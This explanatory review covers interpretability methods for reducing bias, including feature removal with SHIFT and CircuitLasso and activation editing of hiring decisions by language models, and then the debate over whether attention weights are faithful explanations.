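Wang and colleagues made their hate speech detectors fairer by retraining them. Researchers can also change a trained model's activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. If they can find the part of the activations that carries gender or race, they can neutralise it and measure whether the model's decisions become fairer. One team tried this on a classifier that reads short biographies, and another on language models that screen job applicants.

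### A classifier that learned gender instead of occupation

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used it to build a worst-case training set containing only male professors and female nurses. A classifier could get every training example right by recognising occupation, gender or any mixture of the two.

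To see whether the classifier had learned occupation or gender, they tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They scored its answers twice, once against the person's occupation and once against the person's gender, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female" for the gender score. A classifier that used only occupation would score 100% on the first and 50% on the second, and one that used only gender would do the reverse.

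The classifier was a linear model applied to the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Its answers matched occupation 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time. Because the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that it classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

Most remedies for this kind of fault need labelled examples in which one signal appears without the other, such as some female professors, but these may not exist. For instance, if every X-ray that shows a disease came from one hospital, nobody could add X-rays of healthy patients from that hospital to the training set. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that would work without them.

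### How SHIFT works

They called their method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has five steps, of which the last is optional:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the language model's activations as features.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training set, and keep the ones with a large effect.
3. Have a person look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
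4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Retrain the linear classifier on the same training set, with those features still at zero.

In the first step, the autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any given word.

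The second step measures the effect of removing a feature:

effect = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x)

C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so m rises when the classifier gets worse. Measuring each feature's effect on m exactly would take a separate run for every feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimated it by multiplying the gradient of m with respect to the feature by the change in the feature's activity. Suppose a feature's activity is 2, and m falls by 0.3 for each unit of activity. Removing the feature would then raise m by about 0.6, so the classifier was relying on it. To improve accuracy, they computed the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual activity and zero.

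This left 67 features. The researchers read passages of general text that strongly activated each feature and checked which words the language model became more or less likely to produce without it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.

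The table shows the results on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the occupation accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Method | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
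| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The keyword classifier's only input is how similar a biography's activations are to those of 20 chosen words, such as "hospital", "tenure" and "sabbatical". SHIFT beat it, and with retraining came very close to the upper bound in the last row. Retraining on male professors and female nurses improved the results, even though it could have brought the bias back, presumably because the classifier had lost most of the information about gender and had to make better use of the information about occupation.

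The researchers could not run SHIFT on the network's individual neurons because they could tell what almost none of them represented. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave the most influential features an average of 81.5 for interpretability and the most influential neurons 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might have found both harder to interpret.

Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, since the people judging the features had introduced the gender signal themselves. Someone who didn't know about the signal would probably also have rejected a feature for "née", but a signal like the blur in the X-ray study might be much harder to recognise.

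The method also depends on the autoencoder having the right features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cut an autoencoder for Pythia-70M down to an eighth of its features. Removing features then left gender accuracy at 68.2% and worst-group accuracy at 48.6%, and retraining hardly helped. They had more success with full-sized autoencoders given extra training on text similar to the biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5% without retraining the classifier. However, they used gender labels to choose which features to remove, so this doesn't show that a person could have picked them out.

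### A faster version

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced the second step of SHIFT with something much simpler. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the features at a single layer and fits a linear formula that predicts the occupation label from them:

Â = the A that minimises L(y, AᵀZ) + λ · Σ |Aᵢ|

Z holds the features' activity for each biography, y holds the labels, and A holds one coefficient per feature. L is the prediction error. The last term penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them close to zero. A person then reads the features with the largest coefficients and removes the ones related to gender.

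CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. On the much larger Gemma-2 9B, it took 107.4 seconds, compared with 908.4 for SHIFT. These times exclude reading the features (59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT on the larger model), which probably takes longer than either computation.

The two methods were about equally accurate on Pythia-70M. The table gives occupation accuracy on two larger models, with the worst group in brackets:

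| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% (4.1%) | 70.8% (23.4%) |
| SHIFT | 72.8% (43.7%) | 77.1% (67.9%) |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% (50.5%) | 81.5% (69.8%) |
| Keyword classifier | 90.1% (86.8%) | 94.7% (91.5%) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% (92.4%) | 96.0% (90.3%) |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% (92.9%) | 96.9% (91.5%) |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% (91.7%) | 95.7% (90.5%) |

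Removing features was much less effective by itself on these models than on Pythia-70M. It stopped the classifiers from tracking gender, with gender accuracy between 50% and 53%, but they were still poor at telling professors from nurses. The keyword classifier did far better without any debugging. Both feature methods needed retraining to catch up, after which they matched or slightly beat the classifier trained on balanced data.

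### Doctor or male?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, raise a problem for anyone who labels features by hand. Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model picks the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a neuron that causes the model to write "el". If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a job, which is a stereotype. If it represents "male", it is just expressing the person's gender, which is what Spanish grammar demands. On data like the training set the neuron behaves identically either way:

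| Person in the text | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | active | active |
| Woman with another job | inactive | inactive |
| Female doctor | active | inactive |
| Man with another job | inactive | active |

Only the last two rows distinguish the readings, and the training data contains neither kind of person. Lee and colleagues suggest looking at a sentence such as "the doctor is the man", but it mentions both a doctor and a man, so it can't show which one the neuron responds to. "The nurse is a man" and "the doctor is a woman" are better tests because each contains only one of the two. If the neuron is active for both sentences, it may respond to either property, and the researcher can't give it a single label.

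The biographies have the same structure, with professors in place of doctors. From their training set alone, Marks and colleagues could not have told a feature for "woman" from a feature for "nurse". They avoided this problem by training their autoencoders on a large collection of general text, where plenty of women aren't nurses, and interpreting the features on that text. The text needed no labels, because a reader can see whether a passage is about a woman, a nurse or both.

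General text isn't perfectly balanced either, and Lee and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on data in which gender and occupation are correlated may learn a feature that links them. Such a feature might have a different effect in other contexts, so removing it might not fix the bias. The person judging the feature would also face a tradeoff, because removing it would discard some evidence about the job along with some of the stereotype.

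A team using SHIFT would therefore still want a small set of biographies of female professors and male nurses to check the result. Fifty biographies of male nurses are too few to train a good classifier but plenty to tell an accuracy of 25% from one of 76%.

### Ordinary details that brought hiring bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced, unlike the one in the biographies, which researchers created by choosing the training set. They gave language models real information technology résumés from an existing collection and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest that the applicant was Black or white and male or female, and compared how often the answer was yes for each group.

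Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and in a simple test they did. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

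The table shows the gaps for four open-weight models, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants or women.

| Model | Race: simple test | Race: with Meta's details | Race: after the edit | Gender: with Meta's details | Gender: after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
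| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

With one of the instructions, Mistral's racial gap reached almost 15 points. Three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gaps fell to between 0 and 4 points, but they rose to between 5 and 8 when the prompt also called for a top applicant. (The Claude model in the tests with reasoning was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) None of the written justifications the researchers checked mentioned race or gender.

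Every substantial gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. The researchers suspected that talk of diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps were about as large without it. Details from General Motors, and from the software company Palantir for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction.

One of the four instructions explicitly ruled out discrimination both for and against groups that employers have long disfavored, and the models showed a racial gap with that instruction too. Some people would defend a preference for these groups, but an employer that used this instruction would not be getting what it asked for.

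Karvonen and Marks describe the effect of adding details as unpredictable, but acceptance rates may partly explain it. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so a name could rarely change the decision. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted only 40% and Gemma-3 12B only 54%, and these two had by far the largest gaps. When the commercial models were asked for reasoning, their acceptance rates stayed high and the gaps stayed small. The gaps widened when the prompt demanded top applicants, which also lowered acceptance. The simple test may therefore have hidden an existing preference. Acceptance rates can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4o accepted only about three-quarters of applicants in the simple test, and its racial gap there was still only about one point.

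### Moving activations to the midpoint

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to race and another that corresponds to gender. They took a set of artificial decision scenarios, written by a language model, in which the person's race and gender varied. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages for two groups r₊ and r₋. The direction is the difference between them, with each entry divided by how much that entry normally varies (σ), and then scaled so that the whole vector has length 1:

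u = (r₊ − r₋)/σ, divided by its own length

The dot product v·u measures how far an activation v lies along this direction. The midpoint between the groups is

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

The aim is to replace v with a new activation v′ that lies exactly at the midpoint, so that v′·u = b, while changing v as little as possible. Moving at right angles to u doesn't affect v·u, so any such movement would be wasted, and the smallest change has the form v′ = v + t·u for some number t. Since u has length 1, v′·u = v·u + t. Setting this equal to b gives t = b − v·u, and therefore

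v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In an example with two numbers per activation, the group averages are (7, 5) and (1, 1), and σ is (2, 1). Dividing the difference between the averages, (6, 4), by σ gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 8.2 and 1.4 along this direction, so b, their midpoint, is 4.8.

An activation of (6, 4) lies at 6.8 along u, which is 2 above the target of 4.8, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (4.8, 2.4). An activation of (2, 1) lies at 2.0, which is 2.8 below the target, so the edit adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to give (3.68, 3.24). Both activations now lie at the same point along u, but they still differ in other ways, which might reflect something legitimate such as experience.

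A simpler edit would remove the direction by setting b to zero. In the example, that would move (6, 4) to (1.92, −1.44), further from where activations normally lie. When the researchers tried this on the Gemma-3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers, whereas moving activations to the midpoint did less damage.

The edit leaves some trace of the attribute. Dividing by σ tilts u slightly away from the line between the groups' averages, so the averages still differ after the edit. In the example they end up at (4.96, 2.28) and (3.04, 3.72), and a probe could still use that difference to guess the group. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to stop race and gender from influencing decisions without erasing all the information about them in the model.

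They applied the edit for both attributes at every layer and every word. They found the directions without using the résumés, so the experiment also tests whether directions found in one kind of text work in another. An earlier attempt by other researchers to erase race from two smaller models cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

### Residual bias and side effects

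With Meta's details, the edit reduced the average racial gap to 0.6 points or less in all four models. The largest remaining average was Mistral's gender gap of 2.4 points. Karvonen and Marks report that bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, compared with 3.6 before it. With another it favoured men by 3.2 points, and these opposite gaps partly cancel in the average of 0.7. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each gap is based on only about 220 decisions about men and about 220 about women.

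Employers sometimes remove names from résumés to try to prevent bias. To test whether this is enough, the researchers used résumés without names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. With Meta's details, the models favoured applicants from the Black colleges by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points. The edit reduced these gaps to about 1 point or less in three models. In Gemma-3 12B, it turned the 7.6-point gap into one of about 2 points in favour of the white colleges.

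A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so the original gaps don't prove that the models were responding to race. The edit provides better evidence because it used directions found in scenarios unrelated to these colleges, and moving activations along those directions removed most of the effect.

The decline in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7.

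The edit also had a less obvious side effect on overall acceptance rates. In the simple test, it changed no model's rate by more than 1.8 points, but with Meta's details it raised Gemma-3 12B's from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't fully explain them. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's overall rate was higher than even its rate for Black applicants had been before, and Mistral's was slightly lower than its rate for white applicants had been. The edit must have altered something else in how these models judged résumés. An employer might accept a different overall rate but would want to know why it had changed.

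### Later studies of hiring bias

Several studies from 2026 found gaps in the same direction, though often smaller. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen models with paired résumés and found significant gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later with complete data on gender either favoured women or showed no gap. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.9 points.

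*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) traces the preference to the training that teaches models to follow instructions and human norms. Models trained only to predict text showed small effects, while models with this further training were much more sensitive to who the applicant was. They favoured women and Black applicants and penalised disabled ones. The activation edit neutralises only attributes that somebody has labelled, so an edit for race and gender isn't designed to correct the penalty for disability.

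*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), however, reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender in any of its models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Karvonen and Marks averaged over gender when they measured race, so they would have missed a penalty that applied only to Black men.

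The direction of bias can also depend on the type of decision. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended paying them less than men with the same résumé. In some models, women would have earned about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. An edit that equalises interview rates might leave that pay gap unchanged or widen it.

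The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, summarises earlier work in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. It contrasts this with a study of job descriptions in male-dominated fields, where ChatGPT repeated the advertisement's gendered language when judging applicants. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out the detailed job descriptions that real employers would include.

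These studies are about how large the bias is and whom it favours. They don't show whether the activation edit would work on newer models or in other kinds of hiring.

### Whether the edits required understanding

Karvonen and Marks present their edit as an application of interpretability, and in one sense it is. It relies on the discovery that language models often represent a concept as a direction in their activations, and that the same direction tends to work across many contexts. But this discovery is about language models in general. To edit a particular model, they needed only text labelled by race and gender, access to the activations, and some arithmetic. They still don't know why Mistral favored Black applicants when its prompt included information about Meta, and the edit didn't require them to find out.

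An employer could also remove any gap due to names without editing activations, by running each résumé once with a name from each group and averaging the answers. This wouldn't remove gaps due to colleges or other clues to an applicant's race unless someone thought to swap those too. Editing the activations is more useful here because it doesn't require a list of clues.

SHIFT appears to need more understanding, because a person inspects every feature, but there is only weak evidence that this inspection helps. In the original experiment, removing the 55 features that people had judged irrelevant gave the same average accuracy as removing 55 features chosen with gender labels, although it gave better accuracy for the worst-performing group.

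Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure to compare autoencoders. They scored each one by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, where 1 means doing as well as a classifier trained on the desired label. (Marks and colleagues' result without retraining would score 0.86.) In one version, a language model judged the features in place of a person. In another, the researchers selected features using a probe trained on gender labels, without any judging, and found this a good proxy for the original method. The two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.81, which shows that the versions rank autoencoders similarly but not that they remove bias equally well.

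The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports experiments in which the task didn't need sparse autoencoders at all. The post reports that the features that matter respond to individual words or parts of words. This fits Marks and colleagues' description of the features, many of which simply detected gendered pronouns and names. The post concludes that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It adds that later studies got promising results on harder datasets, but still in fairly artificial settings.

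Human judgement has one clear advantage in that it needs no labels for the unwanted signal. This would matter if a classifier relied on something nobody had thought to label, but the biographies don't test that case because gender labels are easy to get. A fair test would hide such a signal from the people who judge the features, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their X-ray tags, and then measure accuracy on data where the signal no longer predicts the answer.

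Editing can also show whether a model uses information that it encodes, as it did with the colleges. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test for credit decisions. The test adds the average difference in activations between two demographic groups to a model's activations, at various layers and strengths, and counts how many decisions flip. If the difference were irrelevant to the decision, adding it should have no systematic effect. The test also compares the two directions, since shifting applicants from one group toward the other might flip more decisions than the reverse.

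To understand their models in more detail, Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to look for signs, in models that seemed fair in the simple test, that bias would appear once they added realistic details. Models with more influential features for race or gender seemed to become more biased later. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they worried that they might be picking out patterns by chance. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

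## Attention weights and the dispute over faithful explanations

When Karvonen and Marks edited a model's activations, they could count how many hiring decisions changed, but a heatmap doesn't include a test like this. If it highlights "insulin" in a patient's notes, a doctor may conclude that the model relied on the right evidence, which is true only if the model really used the word. In 2019 and 2020, language researchers argued about this problem with attention weights, which many papers had presented as explanations without checking them.

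### What attention weights measure

Most of the models in the dispute were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, in this case in both directions. At each word it produces a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight αₜ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average:

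ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

θ holds trained weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.

Each attention weight αₜ applies to a hidden state rather than a word, and the hidden state at "waste" may also carry information from every other word in the review. People still read the weights as explanations because the model already computes them for every prediction, they look like shares of responsibility, and the words with high weights often seem sensible. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, acknowledge that one of them had earlier presented attention this way.

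### Two tests of attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

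"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when the word was left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For LSTM models on the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the attention ranking. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that the low agreement comes from the LSTM mixing information between words.

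For its other test, "Attention is not Explanation" kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found some that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both sets of weights.

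For example, suppose the hidden states of three words would individually produce scores of −4.0, −4.1 and −3.9, because the LSTM has spread the information that the film is bad across all three. Every weighted average lies between −4.1 and −3.9, so the probability of a positive review is about 2% whatever the weights are.

Attention did behave as expected for patients whom the model classified as diabetic. Changing the weights changed those predictions, probably because a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of diabetes and the model needs to attend to them.

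Jain and Wallace acknowledge limits to their tests. They don't treat gradients as the truth about a model, and they grant that unimportant words may add noise to τ. They also admit that the attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's agreement test convincing but objected mainly to their search for alternative weights. A network learns its attention mechanism together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the mechanism and chose new ones separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

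They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to give every word equal weight and see whether the model got worse. On two news tasks its F1 score fell by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter set those tasks aside, since attention can hardly explain a model that doesn't need it. (They kept SST, a task with short film-review sentences, as borderline, although the drop there was also just under 0.01.)

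They also trained the model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied little on SST but a lot for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients look less surprising. This hardly supports using attention as an explanation, though, because a hospital would have only one of the eight models and see only its heatmaps.

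In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the LSTM's attention weights on a simple model that looks at each word without its context. They reasoned that weights that pick out useful words should help this model too.

Finally, they trained a complete second LSTM, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. It minimised this loss:

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

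TVD is the difference between the predictions of the adversary (a) and the original (b), KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much that distance counts. On all four remaining tasks, they found adversaries with about the same F1 as the original and substantially different attention. This answers the objection that no trained model would produce such weights. But the adversaries' weights were mostly poor guides for the simple model, as these F1 scores show:

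| Task | LSTM, own attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. The diabetes result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversary for that task had become less accurate, with an F1 of 0.690. The adversaries for the two film tasks lost little or no accuracy.

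However, the test with the simple model shows only that the weights mark words useful to a different model, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. If an LSTM relied on strange words to reach its answers, faithful weights would guide the simple model badly. Brandl and colleagues' faithfulness measure had the same flaw.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, so an attention heatmap can't be treated as the single correct explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the original search exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, and that trained weights aren't arbitrary. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to get faithful importance scores when attribution methods exist for that purpose. But researchers also need to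 check whether those methods are faithful.

### Faithful, plausible and somewhere in between

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that much of the confusion came from researchers who did not say whether they were testing for faithfulness or plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. If the explanation leaves out race when the model used it, the judge will think the model is fairer than it is. An unfaithful explanation would also mislead people about the other two desiderata. A doctor might approve of reasons the model didn't use, and an engineer might expect the model to work at a new hospital because the heatmap doesn't show that it relies on the old hospital's tag.

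"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that people's approval can't measure faithfulness, because people can only judge whether an explanation looks right. Comparing explanations with words that people have highlighted has the same problem, since it tests whether the model reasons as people think it should. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may well look bad. The paper also warns against assuming that a model can explain itself because of how it is built, since researchers once assumed this about attention and others later disputed it.

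They also argue that an explanation's usefulness to users is not a test of its faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the explanations reveal nothing about what the model relied on. The same explanations would not help a developer repair the model.

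Jacovi and Goldberg also identify assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models show that attention is unfaithful, because models with the same predictions have different heatmaps. But the case for inspecting models depends partly on the idea that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. The adversarial model may have relied on different words, in which case a faithful explanation should differ. The assumption is more reasonable if the models must agree on every possible input, but nobody can test that.

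They expect every method to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation simplifies the model and therefore loses information. So they propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. This is sensible, but it leaves open how faithful a method must be, which probably depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a method's faithfulness score and its ability to detect bias.

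### Deleting the highlighted words

The usual way to put a number on faithfulness is to delete words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language tasks with evidence highlighted by people, use two measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

x is the text, r is the set of words that the explanation highlights, and m is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Suppose m is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the highlighted words, and 0.85 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, which is good, because the model lost most of its confidence without them. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which is also good, because here a low number means that the words were nearly enough by themselves.

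An explanation can score low on comprehensiveness even though the model used the word it highlights. For example, if a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful" and the explanation highlights only "terrible", deleting that word may hardly change the prediction because "awful" remains.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME, and averaged the results over different numbers of deleted words. The table shows results for two of the seven tasks. "Agreement" measures how well the scores match the words people highlighted, and higher is better.

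| Method | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Inference: agreement | Inference: comprehensiveness | Inference: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

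On the film reviews, attention matched people's highlights best and had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, as we would expect of a plausible but less faithful explanation. On the inference task, the words that attention ranked highest were less sufficient than random ones. LIME's good results are partly to be expected, since LIME and these measures both work by deleting words.

A more basic objection is that the shortened text is unlike anything the model has seen. In Jumelet's example, removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great". A model may behave erratically on such input, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 could be due to the broken English. Replacing the word with a blank symbol or a list of zeros has the same problem.

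Researchers can instead fill the gap with other words and average the results. Words chosen to fit the rest of the sentence keep the text natural, but a good guess may restore the information the researchers meant to remove. Choosing words without regard to the sentence avoids this problem but may produce nonsense. Researchers can also retrain the model on texts with the important words already missing, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. But this produces a different model, which may have learned to use whatever evidence was left.

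### Scrambling the model

The dispute is hard to settle because there is normally no known correct explanation to compare against. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recommend checking whether different methods agree, but warn that the methods may all agree and still be wrong. They therefore want each method first to give consistent results on its own across relevantly similar cases. By their argument, the agreement between gradients and leaving words out in Jain and Wallace's tests is encouraging but not proof that either is faithful. Both measure the effect of changing one word at a time, so they could miss the same things.

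*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper led by Adebayo, introduced a way to detect some bad methods without knowing the correct explanation. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change if random numbers replace them. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The researchers randomised the weights of image networks all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also compared heatmaps from a normal network with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

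Many of the methods produced nearly identical heatmaps either way, according to the summary of the results in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). In many cases the heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about the network. People find outlines meaningful, so such a heatmap looks convincing whatever the model has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed. In a later study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps from guided backpropagation barely distinguished spurious X-ray models from normal ones.

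*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this because it found that the results depend on the images used. It trained models on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps for the trained model looked clearly different from those for a random model, so it passed the check. In an ordinary photo with one main object, the heatmaps for both models may outline that object, and the check can't show whether the method or the photo causes the similarity. Passing the check doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong.

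### Languages with known rules

Training a model on a task with only one solution comes closer to providing a known correct answer against which to check explanations. Jumelet's thesis and the paper behind one of its chapters, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, do this with artificial languages. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. The researchers trained a small LSTM until it classified every string correctly, including the test strings. They argue that such a model must be following the rule, since no shortcut would classify every string correctly.

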